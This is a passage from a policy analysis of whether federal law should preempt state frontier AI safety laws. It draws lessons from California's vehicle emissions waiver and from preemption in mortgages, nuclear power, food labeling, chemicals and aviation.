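Keeping reports confidential gives the state only limited help in defending a reporting requirement. In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment applied even to reports that online services would give California in confidence about harm to children. The reasoning in *Sanchez* is also hard to apply to a confidential report, because the report informs no customer or investor. But the *NetChoice* judges objected to making companies judge whether content was harmful to children, and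 said that requiring companies to report other risks from a service might not be a problem.

California would have a strong case for requiring incident reports even under strict scrutiny. Officials cannot respond to a theft they have not heard about, and a company that has just lost control of a model has reasons not to report it. The confidential summaries of risks from internal use are harder to defend because they concern possible future harms, as the public risk assessments do.

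### What a loss would leave standing

A court could block SB 53's publication requirement and leave the rest of the law in force. Developers would still have to write a framework, follow it and report incidents. The state could also amend the law to have developers file the framework confidentially with an agency. Customers and outside researchers would lose the most, because they would no longer have a legal right to see the framework.

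A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has read *Zauderer* broadly since 2001, when it upheld a Vermont rule requiring lamp manufacturers to label products containing mercury. New York could therefore keep requiring public frameworks even if California lost that power, at least until the Supreme Court took up the question. Because the largest developers operate in both states, the public might still see the same documents.

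A Supreme Court ruling against compelled safety disclosures would reach further than any commerce clause decision. Congress can authorize state rules that burden interstate commerce, but it cannot authorize violations of the First Amendment, which also binds Congress itself. The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to publish frameworks, and a developer could challenge that requirement with the arguments it had used against SB 53.

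## What the history of California's vehicle emissions waiver shows

Congress faced a similar choice over car exhaust and settled on a compromise between a ceiling and a floor. The Clean Air Act forbids states to set emission standards for new vehicles, but California can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver to set its own. Other states may then adopt California's standards. The arrangement met little federal resistance for about forty years, while it dealt mainly with smog. After California turned to greenhouse gases, EPA refused, granted, withdrew and restored its permission, and in 2025 Congress revoked three waivers by simple majority. A waiver could let one state go further than a federal AI law, but this history suggests that Congress should not make the state depend on a federal agency's approval.

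### How the waiver works

Section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act bars states from adopting or enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles". States may still regulate how people use vehicles already on the road, as the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) explains.

Under the exception in Section 209(b), EPA must waive the ban, after public notice and a chance for a hearing, for any state that had its own exhaust standards before 30 March 1966, which only California did. The state must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect people's health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones do. EPA can then refuse only if it finds that this determination was arbitrary, that California does not need its own standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards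 conflict with the section on federal vehicle standards, which takes account of technical feasibility, cost and the time manufacturers need. In practice, opponents of a waiver have to show why EPA should deny it.

Under section 177, another state may adopt California's standards without EPA's approval. The state must have a federally approved air quality plan, copy the standards exactly and give manufacturers at least two years' notice. Because of the exact-copy rule, carmakers have to plan for two sets of standards, federal and Californian, rather than a different set for each state.

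By 2025, California had received more than 100 waivers and similar approvals, and 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of its vehicle standards. According to California's regulator, California and these states accounted for 39.7 percent of new light vehicle registrations and 25.4 percent of new heavy vehicle registrations.

### Why Congress made an exception for one state

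Congress first regulated vehicle emissions in 1965, in a statute that did not mention preemption. States then became more active, and carmakers faced the prospect of what a federal appeals court later called "an anarchic patchwork" of programs. Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, her September 2026 opinion on the waivers.

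Early discussions in 1967 favored preempting all fifty states. California's members of Congress won an exception because the state had unusually bad air, had worked on vehicle pollution statewide since 1957, and had written the country's first vehicle emission standards. Senator George Murphy of California promised that his state would act as "a testing agent" for pollution controls and that the whole country would benefit from the research.

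Congress strengthened the exception in 1977 by letting other states copy California and by changing the test for a waiver. The older wording, which CustomsMobile reproduces in its notes to the federal code, let EPA refuse a waiver if California did not need standards "more stringent" than the federal ones. The new wording let California judge its program as a whole, so it could accept a looser limit on one pollutant if a tighter limit on another made up for it.

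A federal AI law that preserved only "more protective" state laws would also need someone to compare state and federal requirements. Under the Clean Air Act, the state makes this comparison. It must compare whole programs rather than individual rules, and the federal agency can reject its conclusion only if it is unreasonable. This leaves much less room for legal disputes.

### What the experiment produced

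The best evidence that California's experiment worked is how much of it the federal government adopted. A federal appeals court found in 1979 that the first federal emission standards came largely from California. In 1988 California required new cars to carry on-board diagnostics, devices that monitor a car's emission controls, and two years later Congress required them nationwide. California had shown that carmakers could build and sell cars with these devices, a more useful lesson than other states could draw from the text of a law.

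The waivers' effect on air quality is harder to measure. Federal standards tightened alongside California's, often by copying them, so a simple comparison between California and the rest of the country would understate the effect. California's regulator set an overall goal for one program of cutting carbon dioxide from new light vehicles by 34 percent between model years 2016 and 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how much emissions actually fell.

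California still has seven of the ten worst areas in the country for ozone pollution, but this does not show that its standards failed, because its geography and weather trap pollution from a very large number of cars. The California Air Resources Board argued in *Pollution standards authorized by the California waiver* that the Los Angeles basin needs all the existing standards and more to meet the federal ozone limit by 2031. State and local regulators warned in NACAA's *CRA Policy Toolkit* (2025) that blocking California's newer rules could raise vehicle emissions nationally. Both bodies were making predictions in defense of programs they help run.

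### From smog to greenhouse gases

In 2002 California became the first state to pass a law requiring cuts in greenhouse gases from new cars. It asked EPA for a waiver in 2005. EPA announced its refusal on 19 December 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California's Waiver Request Under the Clean Air Act to Control Greenhouse Gases*, and issued the formal decision in March 2008. EPA had never before rejected a request outright, or used the "compelling and extraordinary conditions" test to do so, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Clean Air Act*. That test suits smog, which collects over particular cities, much better than gases that warm the whole planet.

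EPA reversed itself in July 2009, six months after President Obama took office. It concluded that opponents had not shown why it should disregard climate change's effects on California's ozone, water supply, wildfires and coasts. In 2013, EPA granted a waiver for Advanced Clean Cars, a program that limited smog and greenhouse gases and required automakers to sell zero-emission vehicles.

Under President Trump, EPA withdrew the greenhouse gas and zero-emission parts of that waiver in September 2019, the first time it had taken back a waiver. Under President Biden, the agency reopened the matter and questioned whether it could validly withdraw a waiver so long after granting it. It restored both parts in March 2022 in a decision titled *California State Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Standards*.

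Under the statutory test, which stayed the same throughout, EPA "shall" grant a waiver unless it makes one of the three findings. Each reversal nonetheless followed a change of president. The word "shall" gave California much less protection once the two parties, which had broadly agreed about smog, disagreed about climate policy.

### What carmakers did

Some carmakers kept to California's standards even after the federal government withdrew the state's waiver in 2019. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen made separate agreements with California to continue reducing emissions. They had already paid to update their fleets, and demand for electric cars was growing.

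Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied for relief from California's standards before Congress revoked the state's authority to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. In June 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards* (Guillén, 2026) reported that manufacturers had warned of "drastic actions", including limits on sales of combustion cars, if a court revived the federal greenhouse gas rules.

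Carmakers followed rules that matched their existing plans and resisted rules that would have forced them to change what they sold. Frontier developers will probably behave similarly if the state laws lapse. They would probably keep their published safety frameworks for a while, but they would have less reason to hire independent auditors. Voluntary compliance would also decline faster in AI, because a carmaker needs years to change its product plans, while a developer can drop a safety test before its next release.

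The carmakers' long planning cycles also affected who could challenge a waiver. Fuel producers sued over the 2022 restoration because they expected to sell less gasoline. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that they could not bring their main claim because they had not shown that carmakers would change their plans if the waiver were struck down. The Supreme Court reversed in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), holding that the fuel producers could sue because they would probably regain at least some of their lost revenue if California's rules were struck down.

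The Supreme Court did not decide whether the waiver was lawful, and the case has since been on hold while EPA reviews its position. But the ruling makes it easier to challenge any similar waiver for AI. If a state frontier AI rule delayed a model's release, a cloud provider or business customer that lost money could try to challenge the federal waiver, even if every developer had accepted it.

### How Congress revoked three waivers in 2025

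The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress quickly cancel new federal agency rules by passing a resolution. The Senate limits debate on the resolution to ten hours and needs only a simple majority to pass it, whereas most legislation needs 60 votes. If the president signs the resolution, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

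EPA had always treated a California waiver as an order, meaning a decision about one applicant, and had stated in the waivers that they were not rules. In February 2025 it changed position and sent three waivers to Congress as rules. They covered Advanced Clean Cars II, which included the 2035 requirement, and two programs for trucks and heavy engines.

The Government Accountability Office concluded in March that the waivers were not rules and that the act did not apply. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its procedures, agreed. The House passed the resolutions anyway, on 30 April and 1 May. Several Republican senators did not want to overrule the parliamentarian directly, so their leaders had the Senate adopt its own interpretation of which resolutions qualified for the fast procedure. The Senate then passed all three by slim majorities, and Trump signed them on 12 June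 2025.

Section 209 itself did not change. Members of Congress had introduced bills to repeal or narrow California's exception, but these would normally have needed 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans got much of the same result with fewer votes by targeting individual waivers.

California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that EPA had relabeled the waivers as a pretext and that Congress had broken its own statute, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. At a February 2026 hearing, Judge Haywood Gilliam said that some of their claims faced "a significant challenge" under an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to Atkins's *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says* (2026). He also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted, according to California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions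 Standards Repealed by Congress*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *California v. United States* summarizes the main argument against the states, which is that courts cannot hear a claim that Congress violated the Congressional Review Act when it passed a law. The states will probably lose, because they need a judge to set aside, over a dispute about Senate procedure, resolutions that both chambers passed and the president signed.

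### The attacks of 2026

On 12 February 2026, EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health. That finding had been the legal basis for federal greenhouse gas standards, which EPA repealed in the same rule. California, Massachusetts and others challenged the rule in court in March, and the case was still pending on 19 November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026).

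The administration also challenged California's older standards. In March the Justice Department sued to stop the original Advanced Clean Cars program, arguing that a federal energy statute preempts it. In June EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one of them seventeen years old (Aber, Freedhoff and colleagues, 2026, *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers to Congress*). In July it sent two more, for ships and harbor craft.

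California had more success against these submissions because it reached a judge before Congress voted. On 2 September Howell ordered EPA to restore the earlier status of the four waivers and to stop reclassifying others. EPA had told Congress that the waivers were rules while telling the court that it had reclassified nothing, which she called "Orwellian doublethink". The administration appealed on 15 September (Shepardson 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). Shepardson (2026) reported in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* that the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote by 4 November, when senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn her ruling. The Democratic Congress that takes office in January 2027 is very unlikely to pass such resolutions, so the remaining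 waivers should be safe from this procedure until at least 2029.

The repeal of the federal standards exposed a danger in the Clean Air Act's original design, because nothing in section 209(a) expressly ends the ban on state standards when EPA stops regulating a pollutant. States can argue that if the Act no longer covers greenhouse gases from cars, it cannot preempt state limits on them either, but a court might disagree. If the administration won all its cases and Congress revoked the older waivers, new cars could have no federal or state greenhouse gas standards.

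The waiver's history makes it more credible that a later government would drop federal AI duties and keep the ban on state ones. It also strengthens the argument for having preemption end when the federal duty ends.

### What an AI waiver would look like

Congress could start with a ceiling like the one in the July version of the FRONTIER Act and add a waiver for states that had already regulated frontier models. The table shows one way to adapt the Clean Air Act.

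| Feature | Clean Air Act | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible states | Those with vehicle standards before 30 March 1966, which means California | Those with a frontier law before 2027, which means California, New York and Illinois |
| Decision-maker | EPA | Commerce Department, advised by its testing center, CAISI |
| Test | State program at least as protective as a whole | Same |
| Grounds for refusal | Unreasonable determination, no special need, or conflict with the section on federal standards | Unreasonable determination, or developers cannot obey both laws |
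| Copying by other states | Identical standards, two years' notice | Identical duties, 90 days' notice |
| When state rules take effect | After EPA approves them | After 60 days, unless Commerce refuses with reasons |
| State rules already in force | Old standards lost their force until EPA waived preemption | Stay in force while the application is pending |

The July text would not let Commerce lower the federal computing-power threshold, so a waiver would help if companies learned to build dangerous models below it. California could extend the same duties to smaller models, and other states could copy it. Commerce would have to allow this unless it could show that California's reasoning was unreasonable or that developers could not comply.

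Congress should leave the "compelling and extraordinary conditions" test out of any waiver for state AI laws. A pandemic started with an AI model's help would threaten Ohio as much as California. California could reply that many frontier developers have their offices there, so a theft of model weights might well begin in the state, but the harm could still fall anywhere. Oil industry groups used a similar argument against the climate waivers, and the test would give an administration opposed to state AI laws an easy ground for refusal.

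The number of eligible states also matters. If only California could apply, developers would face at most two sets of rules, but Illinois would lose its audit requirement unless California adopted one. If all three states could apply, more of the existing state law would survive, but developers could face four sets of rules.

A state without a waiver would still have options. When California's waivers came under threat in 2025, the lawyers Sussman, Lieban and colleagues (2025), in *Up in the Air*, expected the state to consider rules on indirect sources of pollution, such as places that attract a lot of traffic. A state that could not regulate how companies develop AI could similarly refuse to buy models from developers that had not had an audit. This would give developers an incentive to get audited, but it would not bind a company that did not sell to the state.

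### Where the comparison fails

Laboratories can measure exhaust emissions, so EPA can compare a California limit with a federal one in grams per mile. No test measures how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. Commerce could compare deadlines, the companies covered and how often auditors visit, but it could not show that one state's program had reduced risk more than another's. Disputes about which law was more protective would therefore depend more on judgment, and a political appointee would have more room to decide them as the president wished.

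Vehicles have had a federal regulator for decades, while frontier AI has none with comparable powers. This difference was much smaller in 1967, when the federal government had been regulating vehicle emissions for only two years and EPA did not yet exist. Congress let California continue setting its own standards partly because state officials knew more about vehicle emissions than federal officials did.

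California's advantage in AI is weaker than it was in vehicle emissions. The state has a head start in legislation, but its officials do not test frontier models, while the federal CAISI does. California would need to build a capable agency before it could promise, as Murphy did, to do technical research for the whole country. It could still find out which reporting and auditing requirements work, which would help federal regulators.

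The slow waiver process would be a more serious problem. California waited from 2005 to 2009 for its first greenhouse gas waiver. EPA granted a waiver for new rules on lawn and garden equipment at the end of 2024, about 19 months after it asked for public comments. If California's governor signed an amendment to SB 53 in October 2027 and Commerce also took 19 months, the state could not enforce it until May 2029. Carmakers can use that time to redesign a vehicle, but frontier developers would release several generations of models, and the problem the amendment addressed might have already changed.

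Carmakers can also sell one version of a car in California and the states that copy its rules, and a dirtier version elsewhere, though many prefer not to. Frontier developers cannot vary a model's training by state, so an AI waiver would reduce the number of states that write rules without stopping the strictest of them from effectively setting rules for the whole country. Companies that want a federal ceiling mainly to escape California's rules would therefore oppose a waiver almost as strongly as they would oppose a federal floor.

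### Making state authority harder to revoke

California could strengthen SB 53 without federal permission under a federal floor, but under a waiver it would need federal approval for each significant change. Until January 2029, that approval would have to come from an administration that has spent two years trying to displace state AI laws. A waiver is therefore a poor substitute for a floor, though it is better for states than a ceiling with no exception.

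Congress could state in the AI statute that waivers are not rules under the Congressional Review Act. That statement would help in court before a vote, as EPA's own past statements helped California before Howell. But it might not stop a Senate majority willing to reinterpret its procedures, as the 2025 majority was.

State authority would be safer if it didn't depend on federal approval. Congress could write the exception into the statute so that an eligible state's rules take effect automatically, and Commerce could ask a court to block them on the listed grounds. Commerce would then have to prove its case, and it would have no waiver to withdraw or send to Congress. To end the state's authority altogether, opponents would need to pass an ordinary law, which usually takes 60 votes under current Senate practice.

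## What displacing state rules did to safety in other industries

California's emissions waiver left one state with some power to regulate, but in other industries federal law has displaced state rules more completely, with mixed results for safety. After a bank regulator exempted national banks from state lending laws in 2004, those banks made riskier loans and more of their borrowers defaulted. Airlines, by contrast, became extremely safe under a single set of national rules. Much of the difference seems to come from whether a capable federal regulator was already active when federal law displaced the state rules.

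### Mortgages after 2004

Researchers have measured the effects of preemption best in mortgages, because one federal decision freed some lenders from state law while their competitors still had to obey it. Congress had restricted very expensive home loans in 1994, but it set the thresholds so high that lenders made virtually no loans above them. Starting with North Carolina in 1999, states passed stricter laws against predatory lending. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) counts 20 states and the District of Columbia with strong laws before 2007. These laws restricted practices such as charging large fees, penalizing borrowers for paying off a loan early, and lending without checking that the borrower could repay.

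The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state mortgage laws in February 2004. Independent mortgage companies got no exemption. The OCC still supervised the banks through examinations, orders and nonbinding guidelines. Ding and colleagues consider this supervision less strict than the strong state laws and harder for outsiders to see.

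Their study followed about 1.1 million mortgages issued between 2002 and 2006. It counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. The researchers measured how the odds of default on national banks' loans in strong-law states changed after the exemption, compared with national banks' loans elsewhere. They then divided that change by the change for independent companies, which worked in the same housing markets but were not exempt from state law.

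The exemption raised the odds of default on fixed-rate home refinancing loans by 20 percent. About 12 percent of borrowers with such loans defaulted, and an increase of that size would raise the chance of default from 12 percent to about 14 percent. The banks also changed the terms they offered. Before 2004, their odds of putting risky terms in these loans were about two-thirds lower in strong-law states than elsewhere, but by 2005 and 2006 they were only half lower.

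The exemption had almost no measurable effect on adjustable-rate refinancing. On home-purchase loans, the national banks did about as well as the independent companies or slightly better. The researchers suggest that most state laws were stricter about refinancing than about home purchases. That may explain the result for purchases but does not explain the one for adjustable-rate refinancing.

Competition may account for the gap. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) compared lenders operating in the same county in the same month. After the exemption, national banks became about 14 percent (apparently meaning percentage points) more likely than other lenders to include an early-repayment penalty. On average, about 30 percent of loans had such penalties. The average credit score of the banks' borrowers also fell by 40 points.

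In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, lenders that still had to obey state law then took more risk in ways the law allowed. They became 7 percent more likely to offer adjustable-rate mortgages and 4 to 5 percent more likely to offer loans that let borrowers postpone repaying the principal. Their loans also became 3.5 percent more likely to default. These figures come from a draft. The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), also finds more early-repayment penalties at national banks and riskier contracts among their competitors.

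If the independent companies became riskier because of the exemption, they are a poor benchmark for what would have happened without it. The first study would then understate the damage, especially for adjustable-rate loans. AI developers also compete closely, so relieving some of them of a safety duty could put pressure on those still legally bound by it.

The exemption did not cause the mortgage crisis by itself. Companies it did not cover made a very large share of the subprime loans, and lending standards were falling across the country. But in states with strong lending laws, the share of high-cost loans made by lenders that federal law shielded from those laws grew from 16 percent in 2004 to 46 percent in 2007, according to Ding and colleagues. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters, and national banks bought independent mortgage companies.

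The sample includes only loans that lenders had sold to investors, omits any that ended before December 2006, and draws nearly a quarter of its loans from California. The paper concludes that Congress should set a floor and let states go further, but its results support the narrower claim that replacing strict state rules with weaker federal supervision increased risk. The study did not compare a floor with a strict federal ceiling, because no such ceiling existed.

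Removing a state rule can also help the people it was meant to protect. In 2001 the OCC exempted national banks from state limits on overdraft fees. *Overdraft Fee Ceilings and the Unbanked* applies the same research design to that decision and finds that the limits had made banks less willing to serve low-income customers. After the exemption, banks charged more, but more low-income households had accounts.

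### How Congress partly reversed the mortgage decision

Congress responded to the financial crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which narrowed the OCC's power to displace state consumer finance laws. The agency may now do so mainly when a law discriminates against national banks or significantly interferes with their powers, and it must decide case by case. The act also ended the exemption from state law for national banks' subsidiaries, which the Supreme Court had upheld in *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007).

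State officials also kept a role in enforcement. The Court had let state attorneys general sue national banks under state laws that remained valid in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), and Dodd-Frank confirmed that power. The Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law* discusses both cases and the provisions that followed.

Besides giving power back to the states, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and required mortgage lenders nationwide to make a reasonable effort to check that borrowers could repay. State consumer laws could generally be stricter than the bureau's rules. This combination resembles the federal floor that many state officials want for AI, but it came six years after the OCC's decision, and by then millions of families had lost their homes.

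The reversal was also incomplete. The OCC revised its rules in 2011 but kept much of its earlier position on mortgages. In 2024 the Supreme Court was still explaining how judges should decide whether a state law interferes too much with a national bank. Restoring state authority after a mistaken preemption may therefore take another major statute and years of litigation.

### Nuclear power

The OCC replaced state rules with lighter supervision, whereas Congress gave nuclear safety to a federal agency that licenses every commercial reactor. States kept their traditional control over whether they needed a power plant and what electricity should cost. California halted new plants on the economic ground that, without a way to dispose of spent fuel, reactors could run out of storage space and have to close, at a cost nobody could predict. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that reason in *Pacific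 Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The justices declined to look for a hidden safety motive, partly because the state could have refused permits for individual plants on economic grounds anyway.

The same opinion rejected California's broader claim that it could block plants until the federal government had satisfied the state's safety concerns. The odd result was that California could keep a reactor out of the state altogether but could not order a safer design for one. A state that lost its power over frontier AI safety might similarly turn to powers it still had, such as zoning for data centers, even if they were poorly suited to preventing an AI catastrophe.

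Minnesota tried to regulate safety directly by limiting a reactor's radioactive discharges far more tightly than the federal government did. A federal appeals court struck down the limits in 1971, and the Supreme Court affirmed the following year. But the Atomic Energy Commission proposed much stricter discharge guidelines in 1971, and its successor adopted a version in 1975. Minnesota's challenge probably added to the pressure for stricter federal limits.

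Congress had told the Atomic Energy Commission to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and those goals conflicted. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974 by creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar conflict by giving oversight of frontier AI to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote American business.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984) that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar injury suits. A jury had awarded the estate of Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker, $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Federal investigators had found only one violation in the incident behind the suit, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. The parties later settled for $1.38 million.

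In 1988, Congress moved most large nuclear injury cases into federal court, where judges still generally apply state law. Workers also kept some state protection. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court let a nuclear laboratory technician who had reported safety violations sue her employer for emotional distress under state law. The ruling suggests that California's and Illinois's protections for AI whistleblowers might survive if the federal government took over regulation of frontier AI safety, unless Congress expressly displaced them.

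American commercial reactors have caused no established radiation deaths among the public, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Federal control is only one possible reason. Plant operators also reformed their practices after that accident, and the industry built few new reactors for decades.

### Food labels and the cost of a gap

A federal rule cannot protect anyone until it takes effect. Vermont passed the first state law requiring labels on genetically engineered food whether or not other states acted. The law took effect on 1 July 2016, and on 29 July President Obama signed a federal labeling law that displaced it. Vermont stopped enforcing its law by 2 August, according to the Vermont Attorney General's *GE Food Labeling Rule* (2020).

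The federal law required companies to disclose genetically engineered ingredients through text, a symbol or an electronic code, but the Agriculture Department first had to write the rules. VTDigger's *Obama signs into law new federal food labeling requirements* (2016) reports that Vermont's law and an older state law on labeling seeds lost force immediately. Greenberg Traurig's *President Obama Signs GMO Labeling Bill into Law* adds that Alaska, Connecticut and Maine also lost labeling laws, although those had not taken effect.

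Congress gave USDA two years to set a labeling standard, and the department took almost two and a half. The *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018) did not require companies to comply until 1 January 2022. Shoppers therefore went five years and five months without an enforceable state or federal labeling rule, though some large food companies labeled their products voluntarily.

The federal rule also covered less than Vermont's law. Vermont looked at how companies produced a food, while the department exempted refined ingredients, such as many sugars and oils, if tests could no longer detect modified genetic material. Eichenberger, of the National Agricultural Law Center, explains that the Ninth Circuit rejected this exemption in October 2025 because a substance can be present even when a test fails to detect it. The judges also ruled against letting companies rely on electronic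 links and text messages that many shoppers could not readily use.

Neither part of the ruling changed labels immediately. Wiley Rein's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the department planned for a new definition to take effect in January 2028 and sought to keep the electronic options until January 2029. The department could also restore much of the exemption by setting a minimum amount of modified material. Some foods that Vermont's law covered could therefore remain unlabeled more than a decade after Congress displaced it.

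This delay probably did little harm to anyone's health. The department says the label does not convey safety information, and federal agencies separately review genetically engineered foods. But the case shows that a disclosure duty can disappear at once and return years later in a weaker form. A gap in frontier AI reporting could be much more harmful, because officials might miss a theft or loss of control that required an immediate response.

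### Chemicals and a pause with a deadline

Congress handled timing more carefully in a toxic chemicals law it passed weeks before the food labeling law. Under the previous statute, from 1976, EPA had restricted only a handful of the tens of thousands of chemicals already in use, and states filled some of the gap with their own bans. In 2016 the chemical industry accepted stronger federal powers, partly in return for limits on new state rules.

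Once EPA defines the scope of its review of a high-priority chemical, states generally may not impose new restrictions on the uses and risks under review until EPA publishes its evaluation or misses its deadline, whichever comes first. EPA has three years to complete a review, with a possible six-month extension. State restrictions already in force remain in effect during this period, and a state can ask EPA for a waiver.

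If EPA finds that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states cannot add new restrictions on the uses it examined. If EPA restricts a chemical, its rules generally displace state rules on the same risks, except for older state rules that the act protects. The act therefore limits how strict states can be, but usually only after EPA has studied the chemical.

EPA chose 20 high-priority chemicals in December 2019 and defined the scope of its reviews in 2020, which started the pause on state action. By mid-2023, the deadline had passed with most of the reviews unfinished, so states could act again. Without the deadline, EPA's delay would have kept them waiting indefinitely.

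The law also gave EPA powers it could use in practice. In 1991 a federal appeals court had thrown out most of the asbestos ban that EPA issued under the old statute. In 2024 EPA used its new authority to ban the one type of asbestos that companies still imported. The pause delayed some state action, but Congress had paired it with a federal program that could produce binding rules.

A pause of three and a half years might be reasonable for a chemical that companies have sold for decades, but both a pause that long and a slow waiver would take too long for frontier AI. Congress could shorten the pause to a few months and keep existing state duties in force during it.

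### A temporary ban that became permanent

Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act in October 1998. For three years, it barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online commerce. States that already taxed internet access could continue. Supporters argued that a young industry needed time to grow before thousands of state and local governments taxed it in different ways.

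Congress renewed the ban in 2001, let it lapse in November 2003, and restored it retroactively about a year later. After further extensions, Congress made the ban permanent in February 2016, a little more than 17 years after enacting it as a three-year measure. By then, internet access was no longer a young industry. The states with older taxes lost them in the middle of 2020.

This history weakens the argument that an expiry date would give states much bargaining power over AI. Once a ban is in place, companies plan around it and legislators can present its expiry as a new burden. Internet providers kept winning extensions without accepting federal duties in return.

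AI safety rules may be harder to keep suspended than taxes. Few voters object when Congress prevents a tax, while many want more regulation of AI, and a serious incident during a moratorium could change votes quickly. The tax ban is also only one example, and it did not directly concern safety. Still, a state that accepts a three-year moratorium may not get its authority back when it ends.

### Lawsuits over medical devices and drugs

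Federal regulators can miss dangers that appear only after a product reaches the public. Whether injured people can then sue under state law depends heavily on the wording of the federal statute, and Congress wrote different rules for medical devices and prescription drugs.

In 1976 Congress barred states from adding safety requirements to the federal ones for medical devices. Twenty years later, a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery while a doctor was treating his heart disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter after its most demanding review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8 to 1 that this approval blocked his claims against the manufacturer, because a jury verdict would in effect impose a different state safety requirement.

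Courts soon applied *Riegel* to a much larger group of patients. In 2007 Medtronic had stopped selling a type of wire for implanted heart defibrillators because it could fracture. Federal judges dismissed patients' lawsuits over the wires, citing the decision. Medtronic still agreed in 2010 to pay $268 million to settle thousands of claims, so the ruling did not remove all financial pressure. But patients had to negotiate after losing in court, and few could hope to put evidence before a jury.

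Congress never wrote a similar clause for prescription drugs. The plaintiff in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a Vermont musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected a nausea drug in a way that let it enter an artery. A jury found the warning label inadequate, although the FDA had approved it. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6 to 3, reasoning that the drug's maker could have obeyed both federal and state law by strengthening the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. The majority also doubted that the FDA had the resources to monitor every drug on the market, and thought that lawsuits could reveal hidden dangers.

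Two years later, the Court ruled that makers of generic drugs were immune from similar claims, because federal rules required them to copy the brand-name label. Patients who took the same drug could have different rights depending on which version the pharmacist gave them.

Nobody appears to have shown that these rulings made drugs safer than devices. The products differ too much for a simple comparison, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful inventions. The legal lesson is clearer. If a federal law required outside experts to approve a developer's safeguards, the developer might argue, as Medtronic did, that the approval blocked an injury suit. Congress could prevent this by expressly preserving such suits.

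### Why uniform rules worked in aviation

Aviation is the best example for those who want a single national rule. The federal government took charge of air safety in 1926, partly because the industry wanted regulation to reassure the public. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. Congress responded in 1958 by creating what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with broad power over aircraft and airspace.

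Separate state rules would have been especially dangerous for air traffic, since a pilot cannot switch to new altitude rules at each state border. But uniform rules alone did not make flying safe. The FAA must approve an aircraft's design before an airline can use it. It also licenses pilots, inspects airlines, and can ground a type of aircraft when a defect appears. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately, so the FAA does not judge its own performance.

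Pilots and other workers can also report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations that are not crimes or accidents. This gives some support to the case for a single confidential office for AI incidents. However, aviation also has separate public accident investigations, so the public can still learn why people died.

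Several federal appeals courts have held that federal standards govern airline safety, while injured passengers can still seek damages under state law. Aircraft manufacturers also face state claims over defective designs, though a time limit applies to claims involving older small aircraft.

Between February 2009 and January 2025, accidents on US passenger airlines killed only two passengers. A collision near Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people. Better engines, navigation and training account for much of the long-term improvement in safety, and other rich countries saw similar gains. Federal rules helped spread these improvements to every airline, but nobody can compare the result with what would have happened if states had set their own rules.

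The system can fail when the regulator relies too heavily on the companies it oversees. The FAA delegated much of its work on the Boeing 737 Max to Boeing employees, and neither the agency nor many pilots fully understood a new flight-control feature. Two crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A federal AI law that relied on private assessors would face a similar risk if developers could choose lenient assessors and the Commerce Department rarely checked the assessors' work.

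### What separated good results from bad ones

These cases are most useful for identifying conditions that a federal AI law should meet, but they cannot establish a general rule. There are only a handful, and they are better known than most because something went badly wrong or remarkably well. Only the mortgage studies have a convincing comparison group. Aviation and nuclear power had strong federal regulation from early on, so states had few safety rules for federal law to displace.

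| Case | Federal protection when state rules lost force | State power that remained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, 2004 | Supervision weaker than strong state laws | Enforcement of state laws that were still valid | Riskier loans and more defaults in part of the market |
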